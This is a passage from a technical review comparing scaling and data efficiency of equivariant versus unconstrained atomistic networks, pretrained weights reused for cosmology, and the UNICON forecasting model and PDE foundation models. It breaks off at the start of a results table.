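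The other was test-time augmentation, which needs no extra training. The trained network makes predictions for several rotated copies of a molecule, rotates the predicted forces back and averages the results. This lowered the loss a little, but the benefit levelled off after a few dozen rotations. It changed the constant but not the exponent for network size.

Averaging over rotations removes the part of the error that depends on the molecule's orientation. Since this helped only slightly, most of the error must have been present in every orientation. The unconstrained network's main problem had therefore become that it learned less about the chemistry from the same molecules, rather than that it broke the symmetry.

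The experiments were small because each network had to fit on one graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. The largest eSEN had 3.7 million weights and the largest unconstrained network had 79 million. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried a plain transformer, with no list of neighbours and no rotational symmetry, but left it out of the comparison because its loss soon stopped falling. Their results therefore cover a simple message-passing network, not the most general design available.

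### Rotated copies and repeated passes

Rotating the examples makes little difference in a single pass over the data, because every molecule is new, but it helps when training repeats the same molecules. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained their unconstrained network on 1% of the molecules, about 340,000, for 100 passes. Without rotated copies, the network began to memorise the molecules and its progress stalled. With a fresh rotation on each pass, its loss fell with computation just as it had on 34 million different molecules. For this network, rotated copies were almost as good as new data. eSEN also kept its usual rate of improvement on the reduced dataset, and its lead continued to grow with computation.

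Brehmer and colleagues repeated their training data far more often in the experiment where rotated copies largely closed the data gap. Their networks took the positions of 3 to 10 rigid objects at two moments and predicted the position of every corner of the objects' surfaces at the next. The team fixed the computation at 10^18 operations and varied the number of distinct training examples by a factor of 100,000, so the smallest dataset required about 600,000 passes. Without rotated copies, the equivariant network's lead widened as data became scarcer.

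A second set of experiments used unlimited data and varied the computation from 10^16 to 10^19 operations. The equivariant transformer's loss was about half the plain one's at every level of computation. Halving the plain transformer's loss takes about 13 times as much computation (2^(1/0.268)), so the advantage is large in terms of operations. But two networks with the same nominal operation count could differ tenfold in training time, partly because the equivariant one used the hardware less efficiently, so much of the advantage could disappear when measured in hours. For force fields, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured hours as well as operations, and the more expressive equivariant designs still improved fastest.

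The two studies disagree about whether the gap grows with computation, and their fitted exponents show why. If α is the exponent for network size and β the exponent for data, loss falls with computation with an exponent of αβ/(α + β) when computation is divided optimally between network size and data.

| Study and network | Data, β | Size, α | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brehmer and colleagues, plain transformer | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
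| Brehmer and colleagues, equivariant transformer | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, unconstrained | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, eSEN | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.39 |

The data exponents are similar in the two studies, even though one task involves colliding objects and the other molecules. In both, the equivariant network's exponent is about twice that of the non-equivariant network. The size exponents follow opposite patterns. Brehmer's plain transformer gained much from extra weights, which made up for its slower learning from data, while Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's unconstrained network gained little from extra weights or extra data. That network also got worse when they added layers, so they kept it at five. A better unconstrained design might scale more like the plain transformer.

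### A plain transformer on atomic coordinates

The plain transformer failed in one laboratory but worked in another. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) took the architecture of the language model Llama 2, removed the position encoding and gave it the elements and raw coordinates of a molecule's atoms, along with the molecule's charge and spin. Every atom can attend to every other atom. The design does not encode which atoms are close together or that distance matters.

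Training had two stages, both with rotated copies. For 10 passes, the network learned to predict a molecule's coordinates, energy and forces one token at a time, with each quantity rounded into bins. For 60 more, it learned to output unrounded energies and forces. The second stage was often unstable, and when a run went wrong, the team halved the learning rate and resumed. They also needed batches of more than 1,024 structures, whereas Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's main networks trained on batches of 64 or 128. The earlier failure may therefore have come from the training procedure rather than the architecture.

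The comparison used 4 million molecules, test molecules with new compositions and roughly equal amounts of computation.

| | Transformer | eSEN |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 billion | 6 million |
| Energy error (meV) | 118 | 130 |
| Force error (meV/Å) | 18.4 | 13.0 |
| Time for a 100-atom system (ms) | 17 | 26 |

The transformer's energies were 9% more accurate, but its force errors were 41% larger, and forces drive a simulation. It ran faster despite having over 150 times as many weights, because current hardware and software suit transformers well. On the same data, an architecture made for text came fairly close to matching a specialised network. The study has no learning curve for eSEN, so it gives no data multiple.

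Kreiman and colleagues also compared the forces the transformer predicted for a rotated molecule with its forces for the original molecule, turned by the same amount. The average cosine of the angle between the two was above 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.99 corresponds to about 8 degrees. The transformer had also learned to give nearby atoms the most weight. In its early layers, attention between atoms fell roughly with the square of their distance and became weak at around 6 to 12 Å, the range at which designers of specialised networks usually cut off interactions.

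In simulations of ten molecules, the transformer reproduced the distribution of distances between atoms with an error of 0.040, compared with 0.065 and 0.077 for two versions of eSEN. This is surprising because the transformer's forces were less accurate. However, the reference distances came from another neural network, which was larger and trained on more data, and ten molecules are too few for a firm conclusion.

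### Unconstrained networks catch up in 2026

Bigi and colleagues provide the best evidence so far for leaving out rotational symmetry. Their network, PET, is less general than Kreiman's transformer. It still limits each atom's interactions to its neighbours and ignores the order of the atoms. Within each neighbourhood, it runs an ordinary transformer that does not enforce rotational symmetry. They used rotated and mirrored copies of the structures throughout training.

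The largest PET has 730 million weights and was trained on three large materials datasets. On Matbench Discovery, which tests predictions of whether new crystals are stable, it scored 0.924 out of a maximum of 1, almost the same as eSEN's 0.925. On a related test of predicting how well crystals conduct heat, its error was 0.119, compared with 0.170 for eSEN and 0.125 for the best equivariant competitor. These results are averaged over rotated copies of each crystal, but the heat-conduction error was the same without averaging.

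For molecules, Bigi and colleagues trained PET on SPICE, a dataset of drug-like compounds and small pieces of protein. A version with 190 million weights had lower energy errors than the large eSEN on all seven groups of test molecules and lower force errors on five. It was trained for three times as many passes over the data, but each pass took less computation, so they estimate that the total was about the same.

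Among the small versions, however, PET with 14 million weights had larger force errors than eSEN on six of the seven groups. An unconstrained network may therefore need to be large to compete with one that has built-in symmetry. This agrees with the high size exponent of Brehmer's plain transformer, but two sizes of each network are weak evidence.

PET's learned symmetry is approximate, which can affect results. In titanium's body-centred cubic structure, the forces on all atoms cancel by symmetry, even though the structure is unstable at low temperature. An equivariant network therefore leaves the atoms in place, but PET's small errors moved them, and the crystal shifted into a more stable structure. Bigi and colleagues regard this as harmless or even useful, but software that sorts crystals by symmetry could mislabel the result. When PET relaxed about 257,000 crystals, 70% kept their original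 symmetry under a strict tolerance of 0.01 Å, and 88% did under a tolerance of 0.1 Å.

*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) applies a much stricter test of rotational symmetry to many published models. Models with built-in symmetry scored above 0.98, and most reached 1.000. PET and two other unconstrained families scored close to zero. The study recommends more training on rotated copies as a remedy that takes little compute. PET's developers already train on rotated copies, so more of this training would probably reduce the remaining error but not eliminate it.

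A low error on test molecules also does not guarantee a correct simulation. Ananth and Yue (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials*, proved that a network can have tiny average errors in energy and force and still produce an almost entirely wrong simulation. The network may wrongly assign a low energy to an arrangement of atoms that almost never occurs. This mistake hardly affects the average error, but a simulation that reaches the arrangement can stay trapped there for a time that grows exponentially with the number of atoms. The proof describes a worst case and does not show that any existing model behaves this way. Under some assumptions, even a network with built-in symmetry can produce the wrong distribution of structures.

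### What each comparison holds fixed

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when the amount of data, the computation and the number of passes are considered separately. In one-pass training, a smaller dataset also means less training, and rotated copies add nothing. Under these conditions, the equivariant networks learned considerably more from each example in both studies. With a fixed dataset and many passes, an unconstrained network can use rotated copies to make up for missing examples, but this takes more computation. A laboratory with few DFT calculations and plenty of processor time can therefore do without built-in symmetry more easily than one would expect from the one-pass exponents.

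Comparisons at equal computation still disagree. Equivariant networks did clearly better in the two scaling studies, the plain transformer had a mixed result, and the large PET did better in most of its comparisons on molecules. The most likely reason is that the unconstrained networks differed in quality. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a basic design that they could not usefully improve by adding layers, whereas PET's developers had refined theirs over several years. Theory allows either outcome. *Drawback of Enforcing Equivariance and its Compensation* (2025) shows that forcing every layer to be symmetric can reduce what a network of a given size can represent, and that a larger network can make up for the loss. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026) attributes the value of equivariance to data efficiency, since simpler designs can in principle represent the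 same functions.

Nobody has yet measured how many times more data the strongest unconstrained networks need to match networks with built-in symmetry. That would require training PET and eSEN on, say, 10,000, 100,000 and a million structures, adding rotated copies of the structures for PET and using the best number of passes through the data for each network. The published results in which PET does better come from large datasets, where an advantage in data efficiency matters least.

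Many chemists will never train a force field from scratch, and the pretrained models they use may already have learned rotational symmetry. Bigi and colleagues fine-tuned a PET model, pretrained on a large materials collection, on another dataset less than a thousandth of the size. Compared with a PET trained only on the small dataset, it needed less than a twentieth as many training passes and had half the error. They suggest that a network that has already learned rotational symmetry does not have to relearn it. The experiment shows that pretraining saves data, but not that it cancels the advantage of built-in symmetry, because an equivariant network pretrained on the same collection would also benefit and they did not fine-tune one for comparison.

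## Cosmological data: reusing weights trained on text or on collisions

Bigi and colleagues pretrained and fine-tuned their force field on the same kind of data. Other groups have started from weights trained on very different data, such as ordinary text or particle collisions, and adapted them to simulations of the universe. These simulations are scarce, so even a modest reduction in the number of training examples needed would be valuable. To measure how much the earlier training helps, researchers also train the same network from random weights and compare the results.

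### A radio signal from early hydrogen

Neutral hydrogen gas emits and absorbs radio waves with a wavelength of 21 cm. The expansion of the universe stretches these waves by a factor of 1 + z, where z is the redshift of the gas. Waves from z = 35, about 80 million years after the Big Bang, arrive with a wavelength of 756 cm, and those from z = 5, about 1.2 billion years after it, arrive at 126 cm. A telescope that records many wavelengths therefore maps the sky at many moments in the universe's history. Stacked in order, the maps form a three-dimensional block called a lightcone, with two dimensions of sky and one of time.

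The first galaxies gradually ionised the hydrogen around them, and ionised hydrogen gives no 21 cm signal. The size and timing of the resulting holes in the maps depend on how galaxies formed and on the properties of dark matter. The Square Kilometre Array should be able to map the signal over more than half of the observable universe.

We can observe only one sky, and its correct labels are unknown, so the training examples have to come from simulations with known settings. Heneka and colleagues used a fast, approximate simulation program to make around 5,000 lightcones, each with 140 × 140 × 2,350 values, or about 46 million. Programs that follow the gas in full detail need much more computation, and fewer of their results are public.

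### Qwen2.5 with connectors for numbers

Heneka and colleagues kept the 24 transformer blocks in the middle of Qwen2.5, which contain about 360 million of the network's half-billion weights. They made each connector a single linear layer, because a larger one might have solved the task by itself.

Besides the control with random weights in the middle blocks, the study included dedicated networks, which were smaller transformers trained only on lightcones. These have the same general design as Qwen2.5, with no built-in knowledge of the 21 cm signal, so the study tests the value of text-trained weights but not of a specialised design.

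### Estimating six settings of the simulation

The first task was to estimate six parameters from a lightcone: the density of matter, the mass of the dark matter particle, and four quantities that describe how early galaxies formed stars, ionised gas and emitted X-rays. The researchers averaged each map over the whole sky, then over groups of 50 points in time, reducing each lightcone to 47 numbers. They used 3,800 lightcones for training, 960 for validation and 250 for testing. The middle blocks stayed frozen, so training changed only about 27,000 weights.

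The network gave both an estimate and an uncertainty for each setting. For a single setting with stated uncertainty σ, the loss is

loss = ½ · [(error/σ)² + log σ²].

The first term penalises errors that are large compared with the stated uncertainty, and the second penalises stating a large uncertainty every time. The full version also covers how errors in different settings are related.

A dedicated network with 1 million weights had the lowest loss, followed by the text-trained version, the version with random middle blocks, and a dedicated network with 32,000 weights. The paper shows these losses only as graphs, but the text-trained version had a lower loss than the random one with all three prompt formats, averaged over eight runs. Its estimates were only slightly better than the random version's. For many values of the settings, the text-trained version's estimates almost matched those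 of the 1-million-weight network, which was clearly better on the density of matter and on light dark matter particles.

The 1-million-weight network was trained for much longer, with 40,000 passes over the data against 1,500. However, the researchers did not tune its settings, and it has only 1/360 as many weights as the middle of Qwen2.5. A cosmologist who wanted the best estimates from these 47 numbers would have little reason to use the language model.

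The random version outperformed the small dedicated network even though both had about the same number of trained weights. Random blocks mix the 47 inputs in hundreds of different ways, and the output connector can pick out a useful combination. Removing some of the random blocks made the results worse, which supports this explanation. Without the random control, a reader comparing against the small dedicated network would have attributed to the text a benefit that mostly came from the architecture.

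### Predicting the next piece of a map

For the second task, the network received two consecutive maps and predicted the next ten, one patch of 14 × 14 pixels at a time. Heneka and colleagues again trained on 3,800 lightcones, with 540 for validation and 750 for testing, and added rotated, mirrored and shifted copies. They trained all the weights in one version, used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) in two others and froze the middle blocks in a fourth. The table shows the mean squared error for the next patch.

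| Weights trained | Text-trained | Random start | Dedicated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 million (all) | 0.0839 | 0.0871 | same as random start |
| 5.5 million (LoRA) | 0.0875 | 0.098 | 0.0951 |
| 2.2 million (LoRA) | 0.0930 | 0.2232 | 0.1039 |
| 1.0 million (middle frozen) | 0.099 | 0.2186 | 0.116 |

The text-trained version had the lowest error in every row. The random version did no better than a dedicated network, and in the last two rows its error was about twice as large. With 2.2 million trained weights, it produced patches with a realistic range of brightness but could not predict how the large-scale structure would develop, although random mixing had been good enough for summarising 47 numbers.

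The dedicated networks in the lower rows are at a disadvantage because they have as many *trained* weights as the text-trained version, but that version also has hundreds of millions of frozen ones. The largest dedicated network, with all 360 million weights trained from scratch, did as well as the text-trained version with LoRA on 5.5 million weights. Only full fine-tuning of the text-trained version beat it, by about 4%. This small gain is the fairest measure of how much pretraining on text helped on this task.

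### Faster training or fewer examples

Heneka and colleagues describe the text-trained network as data-efficient, but they never varied the number of lightcones. Their graphs plot loss against the amount of training on the same 3,800 lightcones. Reaching a given loss in half as many passes would save computation but would still require all 3,800 lightcones.

The pretrained network converged faster than the randomly initialised one and had a lower error after a fixed amount of training. The lower error suggests that the randomly initialised network would need more lightcones to catch up, but we can't tell how many from these experiments, and longer training might close part of the gap. Training both networks on 400, 1,200 and 3,800 lightcones until their validation losses stopped falling would show how the error of each depends on the amount of data.

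With 4 million molecules to train on, pretraining a network on jets saved time but did not improve the final result. In *OmniMol*, Elsharkawy, Mikuni and colleagues (2026) started from the jet-trained OmniLearned network and trained it to predict the energies and forces of molecules. After two passes over the data, the errors of the 43-million-weight version were less than half those of the same network trained from scratch. After 100 passes, the pretrained network's errors were 7% to 8% larger.

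With only 100,000 molecules, the pretrained network's errors were 27% to 29% lower. This is better evidence that pretraining can replace some training examples, at least when examples are scarce.

Text-trained weights have also been less useful on another kind of physics data. In *Cross-Domain Transfer with Particle Physics Foundation Models*, Krzmanc, Mikuni and colleagues (2026) used 6 million simulated collisions between neutrinos and atomic nuclei to compare random weights with weights from BERT, an older language model, and from networks pretrained on jets. The text-trained weights made training slightly faster on a classification task but did not improve the final result, and they gave no benefit when the task was to estimate energy. The jet-trained weights reached a lower loss with the same amount of computation on both tasks.

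Krzmanc and colleagues point out that this result differs from the clearer benefit on cosmological maps. The difference may be due to the amount of data, since they had about 1,600 times as many training examples as Heneka and colleagues. But the two studies also used different language models, so only an experiment that varied the number of examples could show whether the amount of data is the reason.

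### From particle jets to galaxies

Jets may be a better starting point than text because a jet and a simulated universe are both sets of points with no natural order. In *Omnicosmos*, Mikuni, Elsharkawy and Nachman (2025) adapted OmniLearned, a domain foundation model trained on jets, to cosmology. They used a small version with about 2 million weights and gave it the positions of up to 5,000 dark matter halos, the clumps of dark matter in which galaxies form.

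The researchers could keep most of the network and needed new random weights only where the inputs or outputs had a different shape (0.09% of all weights). They also replaced the particle-physics quantities calculated for neighbouring points, such as combined mass, with distances and angles.

The network had to estimate Ω_m, the share of each simulated universe's energy that is matter, and σ₈, which measures how unevenly the matter is spread. A third task was to predict each halo's speed and direction. The table gives R² for networks trained on all the available simulations, 600 in the CAMELS-SAM collection and 19,651 in Quijote.

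| Task | Best earlier method | Same network from scratch | Pretrained on jets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ω_m, CAMELS-SAM | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| σ₈, CAMELS-SAM | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Velocities, CAMELS-SAM | 0.287 | 0.298 | 0.298 |
| Ω_m, Quijote | 0.85 | 0.838 | 0.849 |
| σ₈, Quijote | 0.84 | 0.868 | 0.871 |
| Velocities, Quijote | 0.435 | 0.470 | 0.471 |

With only 100 CAMELS-SAM simulations, the jet-trained network matched or beat the estimates of Ω_m and σ₈ that earlier methods made with 600, so the data multiple is at most about 0.17. Pretraining accounts for only part of the saving. The same network trained from scratch on 600 simulations also beat the earlier methods, so part of the saving comes from a better architecture. Adapting the pretrained network took about four hours on a graphics processor, excluding the pretraining on a billion jets.

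For Ω_m on Quijote, the jet-trained network only matched a standard statistic, the two-point correlation function, which measures how much more often than by chance two halos lie a given distance apart. With all the simulations, it also matched a network trained from scratch on both velocity tasks and, within the uncertainty, on σ₈ for Quijote. Its clearest lead was on the smaller collection, and Mikuni and colleagues report that pretraining made less difference once thousands of simulations were available.

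### A less favourable retest

Two of the three OmniCosmos researchers later helped to repeat the comparison on the same collections in *Borrowed Models & Synthetic Pre-Training* (Wu, Mikuni and colleagues, 2026). This study also pretrained the network on easily generated artificial data, with 50,000 examples of each type. With the two larger training sets, no pretrained version had an advantage over training from scratch. With 100 simulations, only one version, pretrained on artificial points rather than jets, consistently did at least as well as training from scratch. With 48 simulations, the OmniLearned weights generally matched or beat training from scratch, but the version pretrained on those artificial points did best overall.

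These points came from log-normal distributions, which roughly imitate the uneven distribution of galaxies and take very little computation to generate. In the 2025 study, the jet-trained network had outperformed a network trained from scratch on Ω_m and σ₈ at every size of the CAMELS-SAM training set. Its advantage may therefore depend on details of the training. A cosmologist with 100 simulations should try pretraining on simple synthetic data like these points before trying a model trained on collisions.

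Pretraining on jets worked better for Wu and colleagues on a second task, which involved stellar streams. A stream is a long trail of stars that a larger galaxy has pulled out of a smaller one. The network estimated the smaller galaxy's original mass from the positions of 4,000 simulated stars. The team also tried pretraining on simple shapes, including balls of points densest in the middle. The table shows R².

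| Training streams | From scratch | Pretrained on jets | Pretrained on balls of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.536 | 0.845 | 0.751 |
| 60 | 0.767 | 0.883 | 0.898 |
| 180 | 0.951 | 0.950 | 0.944 |
| 600 | 0.973 | 0.965 | 0.963 |

These are learning curves, so they do show a saving in examples. With 24 streams, the jet-trained network scored 0.845. If R² rises in a straight line as the logarithm of the number of streams grows, the network trained from scratch reaches that score with about

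60 × 3^((0.845 − 0.767)/(0.951 − 0.767)) ≈ 96 streams,

four times as many. The same calculation gives about 120 streams to match the jet-trained network's score with 60, a factor of two. By 180 streams the saving had disappeared. In the terms used by Hernandez and colleagues, the effective data transferred fell from about 70 streams to 60 and then to none.

With 60 streams, pretraining on no more than 6,000 balls of points worked about as well as pretraining on a billion jets. This suggests that much of the benefit at that size had little to do with particle physics. The network may have learned from the balls to measure how widely points are spread, which is useful here because heavier galaxies leave wider streams.

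But other results do not fit this idea. Pretraining on balls with evenly spread points gave an R² of only 0.241 with 24 streams, far worse than training from scratch. With 60 streams, pretraining the network to predict the length or width of other simulated streams also did worse than no pretraining, even though the pretraining data looked just like the data in the final task. Wu and colleagues write that the mechanism behind this transfer is still unknown.

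### Useful scale or useful structure

Weights from unrelated data could help for two main reasons. The simpler one is that they are already a good size. In a plain 24-layer network, a signal that shrank by 10% at every layer would end at only 8% of its original size (0.9²⁴ ≈ 0.08), and one that grew by 10% at every layer would end almost ten times as large. Normalising layers limit this problem but do not remove it. Pretraining adjusts the weights until signals pass through the network well, which could make later training easier on any kind of data.

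The other explanation is that the arrangement of the weights remains useful on new data. To predict text, a network has to find related tokens that may be far apart, copy information between them and combine it. A network trained on jets has to relate neighbouring points in space. Either ability might help in analysing a map of the universe.

A simple control can separate the effect of the pretrained weights' scale from that of their structure. Researchers calculate the average and spread of each block of pretrained weights, then draw random weights with the same average and spread, which keeps the scale but removes the structure. If the new network does as well as the pretrained one, scale explains the benefit. Any gap must come from the arrangement of the weights or from finer details of their distribution.

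Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, found that scale alone could make training on medical images much faster, but even the complete pretrained weights hardly improved final accuracy on a large set of eye photographs. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, applied the control to GPT-2, an early language model, with its main layers frozen. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 91.7% with ordinary random weights, 97.2% with random weights of the right scale and 98.0% with text-trained weights, so scale explained most of the gain. On small colour photographs, the figures were 61.7%, 56.5% and 68.2%, in the same order. The right scale lowered accuracy here, so the benefit of text must have had another source.

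Lu and colleagues also tried pretraining the network solely to recall strings of random bits. This raised its accuracy on the digits to 97.8%, almost as high as text did, but to only 62.6% on the photographs. Part of the benefit of text-trained weights may therefore come from an ability as basic as copying earlier tokens, although the bit training also changed the scale of the weights.

Georgiou, Kakogeorgiou and Brüningk (2026), in *From Natural Images to Medical Scans*, studied networks that generate medical images. Starting from weights trained on ordinary photographs improved the main quality score by 21% to 34% in networks that work directly on pixels. Random weights with the same scale did not reproduce the gain. Photographs and scans are both images, so this result may not apply to reusing weights trained on text for lightcones.

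Heneka and colleagues did not run the scale control, so their comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations. One of their results does suggest that structure matters. They placed the 47 numbers between the markers that normally surround a user's message to Qwen2.5. The markers contain no information about the universe, but they clearly improved the text-trained network and made little difference to the random one. Adding the control to the regression task would take little compute, because only 27,000 weights need training.

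As a different control, Mikuni and colleagues pretrained the same network on 10 million artificial point clouds. With its transformer blocks frozen, this version scored 0.58 for Ω_m on CAMELS-SAM, compared with 0.89 for the frozen jet-trained version, so pretraining on arbitrary data is not enough. But the control is weak, because the points in each cloud were independent of one another and the network could not learn from them how neighbours are related.

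The most direct evidence for structure comes from NEXUS, a small network without attention that Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Lightweight Foundation Model for Collider Physics with Multi-Domain Adaptation*. They pretrained it on particle tracks, then gave it six measurements of each piece of a gravitational-wave signal, matching each measurement to the track property it most resembled. The three types of signal formed separate groups inside the network, but not when the researchers assigned the measurements to the inputs at random. The weights were identical in both cases, so their scale cannot explain the difference. However, the researchers judged the separation from a two-dimensional plot, and NEXUS was much less accurate than methods designed for gravitational waves.

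## Forecasting rivers, traffic and fluids with one pretrained numerical model

The networks adapted to cosmology were first trained on text or particle collisions. Other developers pretrain a model on many numerical datasets, always to predict a system's future state from its recent past. UNICON forecasts rivers, road networks and many other systems, and adapts to a new system from worked examples. Models for simulated fluids usually need fine-tuning instead. Researchers have compared both kinds of model with specialised networks trained on a single system.

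### How UNICON uses examples

UNICON has 41.6 million weights, far fewer than most language models. Its developers at the National University of Singapore trained it in 28 hours on two GPUs, using 216 gigabytes of data from 20 sources. Eight of these sources cover weather, land, soil and oceans, four cover rivers, and two each cover traffic, power grids, sunlight, and the movement of people by subway or bicycle.

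In UNICON's graph of the river data, each point is a catchment, the area that drains into a river, and has 15 daily quantities: streamflow and 14 weather variables. An example pairs a history, such as the past 30 days, with the state of the system at a later time, such as the next day. The network receives the sequence

history 1, future 1, …, history 5, future 5, new history

and predicts the future that belongs to the new history.

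The input does not include the names of the variables or how far ahead to forecast, so UNICON has to infer this from the examples. Each layer first combines information from related points and different variables, then compares the same variable at the same point across all the examples. If the examples show a river rising the day after heavy rain upstream, the network can apply that pattern to the new history.

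### Nine systems at three distances from training

| Relation to the training data | System | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Same source, unseen period | PEMS04 | Traffic flow at 307 sensors, up to an hour ahead |
| Same source, unseen period | CAMELS-US | Streamflow in 531 US catchments, next day |
| Familiar field, new dataset | PEMS07 | Traffic flow, up to an hour ahead |
| Familiar field, new dataset | METR-LA | Traffic speed, up to an hour ahead |
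| Familiar field, new dataset | CAMELS-CL | Streamflow in 462 Chilean catchments, next day |
| Familiar field, new dataset | LamaH-CE | Streamflow in 855 Central European catchments, next day |
| New field | AirQualityBench | Six pollutants at 3,720 stations, up to six hours ahead |
| New field | WikiMaths | Views of 1,068 Wikipedia pages on mathematics, next day |
| New field | SuperMAG | Magnetic field at the ground in the storm of May 2024, 30 minutes ahead |

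The developers compared UNICON on each system with a specialised network trained on that system and with a nearest-neighbour baseline. The baseline takes the same five examples as UNICON and averages their futures, giving more weight to examples whose histories are more similar to the new one.

*A foundation model of numerical intelligence with cross-disciplinary generalization* presents the results in a graph, as rescaled scores:

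score = (baseline's error − UNICON's error) / (baseline's error − specialist's error).

A score of 0 means that UNICON only matched the baseline, and 1 means that it matched the specialised network. UNICON did substantially better than the baseline on all nine systems and generally approached the specialised networks, matching a specialised network on WikiMaths.

The rescaling makes it hard to judge how large the remaining gaps are. In a hypothetical example, the baseline's error is 20 and UNICON scores 0.8. If the specialised network's error is 10, UNICON's is 12, which is 20% higher. If the specialised network's error is 2, UNICON's is 5.6, almost three times as high.

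The baseline may also be too easy to beat. A river's flow tomorrow is often close to its flow today, but the baseline only averages what happened after similar periods in the past. For many of these systems, repeating the latest measurement would be a harder baseline to beat. The developers also did not compare UNICON with general time-series models, which also compete with tuned supervised networks.

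On LamaH-CE, UNICON was more accurate than the specialised network when rivers were low but less accurate when they were high. The specialised network would therefore be better for forecasting floods, even if the two had equal average errors. UNICON was also less accurate one day ahead but more accurate at intermediate horizons. The comparison across horizons is fair because the developers trained a separate specialised network for each one.

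On WikiMaths, UNICON was more accurate than the specialised network, LAMP, at the longest horizons, up to 14 days. However, LAMP was trained to predict only the next day, so the developers fed its predictions back into it to reach later days, and its errors could accumulate. UNICON received examples with the right horizon and predicted each day directly. The one-day comparison is fairer, although it covers only 73 test days.

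### What a language-model agent added

The developers also let a language-model agent decide how to use UNICON on each system. The agent could call the frozen network repeatedly with different examples, use earlier data to test ways of combining the predictions, and submit a fixed procedure for the test period. This improved the results on most systems. With the agent, UNICON beat the specialised networks on WikiMaths and CAMELS-CL.

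On WikiMaths, the gain came from choosing different examples. The agent's procedure starts with the usual prediction, ŷ₀, and makes three more. One uses examples from the same day of the week, another uses examples with similar levels of activity, and the third uses the 12 most similar examples. The final forecast is

ŷ = ŷ₀ + a · [0.41(ŷ₁ − ŷ₀) + 0.31(ŷ₂ − ŷ₀) + 0.41(ŷ₃ − ŷ₀)],

where a is between 0 and 1 and depends on how much the three extra predictions disagree.

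On CAMELS-CL, the agent instead moved each prediction towards the river's current flow, using a weight estimated for each catchment from earlier data. UNICON itself stayed frozen, but the procedure included a small model fitted to Chilean rivers. The same correction might also have improved the specialised network, but the paper reports no such test.

The procedures for CAMELS-US, air quality and the magnetic storm also used recent measurements to adjust UNICON's predictions. This suggests that UNICON did not fully use the latest values in its input. On LamaH-CE, the agent found no adjustment that worked consistently, so it kept the original predictions.

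### What the examples contribute

To check that UNICON learns from the examples, the developers changed them while keeping the network and the new history the same. On five of the systems, they compared the five most similar examples with five randomly chosen examples, five histories paired with the wrong futures, five examples with values replaced by random numbers, and no examples. The most similar examples gave the lowest error, followed by the randomly chosen ones, and the other three conditions were worse. UNICON therefore uses the relation between each history and its future, and benefits further when the examples resemble the current situation.

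One similar example produced most of the improvement on air quality, web activity and the magnetic storm, but the comparison with no examples probably exaggerates its value. During training, the developers did not score the network's prediction for the first history in a sequence, because no example came before it. The network therefore never learned to forecast without examples, and without them it has no indication of how far ahead to predict. A single example may help largely by supplying that information. Comparing UNICON's one-example forecasts with forecasts that repeat the latest measurement would show more clearly how much it had learned about the system.

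One example also contains a lot of data because it covers the whole graph. An air-quality example has 24 hours of readings for six pollutants at 3,720 stations. That gives up to 535,680 input values and 22,320 values to predict, with fewer of both when measurements are missing.

The developers also select the five examples from a much larger store of past observations. The store covers three years of hourly readings for air quality and the first 584 days of the series for WikiMaths. Each WikiMaths example needs eight days of history, which leaves 576 possible examples, the same as LAMP's number of training targets. UNICON receives five of them for each forecast, but over 73 test days it could use up to 365 different ones. If the whole store is counted, the data multiple on WikiMaths is about 1 rather than 5/576.

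The results with random examples are better evidence that UNICON could work with little data, because just one or two random examples helped in all three new fields. But even in these tests, the developers used the full training period to put each variable on a common scale. They could measure the data multiple properly by limiting both UNICON's store and LAMP's training set to the same 30, 100 or 300 days and comparing the errors.

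### Twenty sources for the price of one

The developers also trained versions of UNICON on 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 sources, with the same number of weights and total computation. Versions trained on a single source did well on that source and poorly elsewhere. Adding sources improved forecasts for systems outside the training data, including those from new fields.

More surprisingly, it reduced accuracy on the original sources only slightly. The 20-source version used only about one twentieth of its computation on PEMS04 traffic, yet it was nearly as accurate there as a version that used all of its computation on PEMS04. A version trained only on PEMS04, with one twentieth of the computation, was much less accurate. The same was true of CAMELS-US rivers. Training on the other 19 sources must therefore have taught the network something useful about traffic and rivers, or at least about how to learn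 from examples.

An earlier study by the same group supports the second possibility. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph In-Context Operator Networks for Generalizable Spatiotemporal Prediction*, trained networks on air-quality data from two Chinese regions. With the same data and number of training steps, a network that learned several forecast horizons from examples did better on the harder tasks than networks trained for one horizon without examples. Examples helped the example-based network much less when it was trained on only one horizon. A network that always has the same task can learn that task directly, so it gains little from using the examples.

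The 20-source experiment divided computation among the sources, not data. The 20-source version took fewer training steps on PEMS04 but could still draw on the whole PEMS04 training record, so the experiment does not show that a pretrained model needs only a twentieth of the data from each system. Cutting the PEMS04 record to one twentieth while keeping the other 19 sources complete would show whether data from other systems can replace missing traffic data.

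### Simulated fluids

Researchers have varied the amount of training data in studies of simulated fluids. Partial differential equations (PDEs) describe how quantities such as pressure and velocity change over space and time. Conventional programs solve them in many small steps, which can take a lot of computation. Researchers therefore train networks to predict the later frames of a simulation from the earlier ones. A PDE foundation model is a network pretrained on simulations of many systems.

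Park, Koric and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Accuracy*, fine-tuned four such models and compared them with two specialised designs, FNO and DeepONet, which they trained from scratch on each system. The best of the four overall was Walrus, a model with 1.3 billion weights from the research group Polymathic AI, pretrained on 19 kinds of simulation. The measure of error for each frame is

VRMSE = √(mean squared error / variance of the true values),

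so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting the frame's average value everywhere. The table shows the error over 11 early frames. The largest training set had 64 simulations, or 32 for the first system. The last column gives the data multiple for matching FNO's result with the largest set.

| System | FNO, largest set | Walrus, 1 simulation | Walrus, 4 | Walrus, 16 | Walrus, largest set | Data multiple |
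|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
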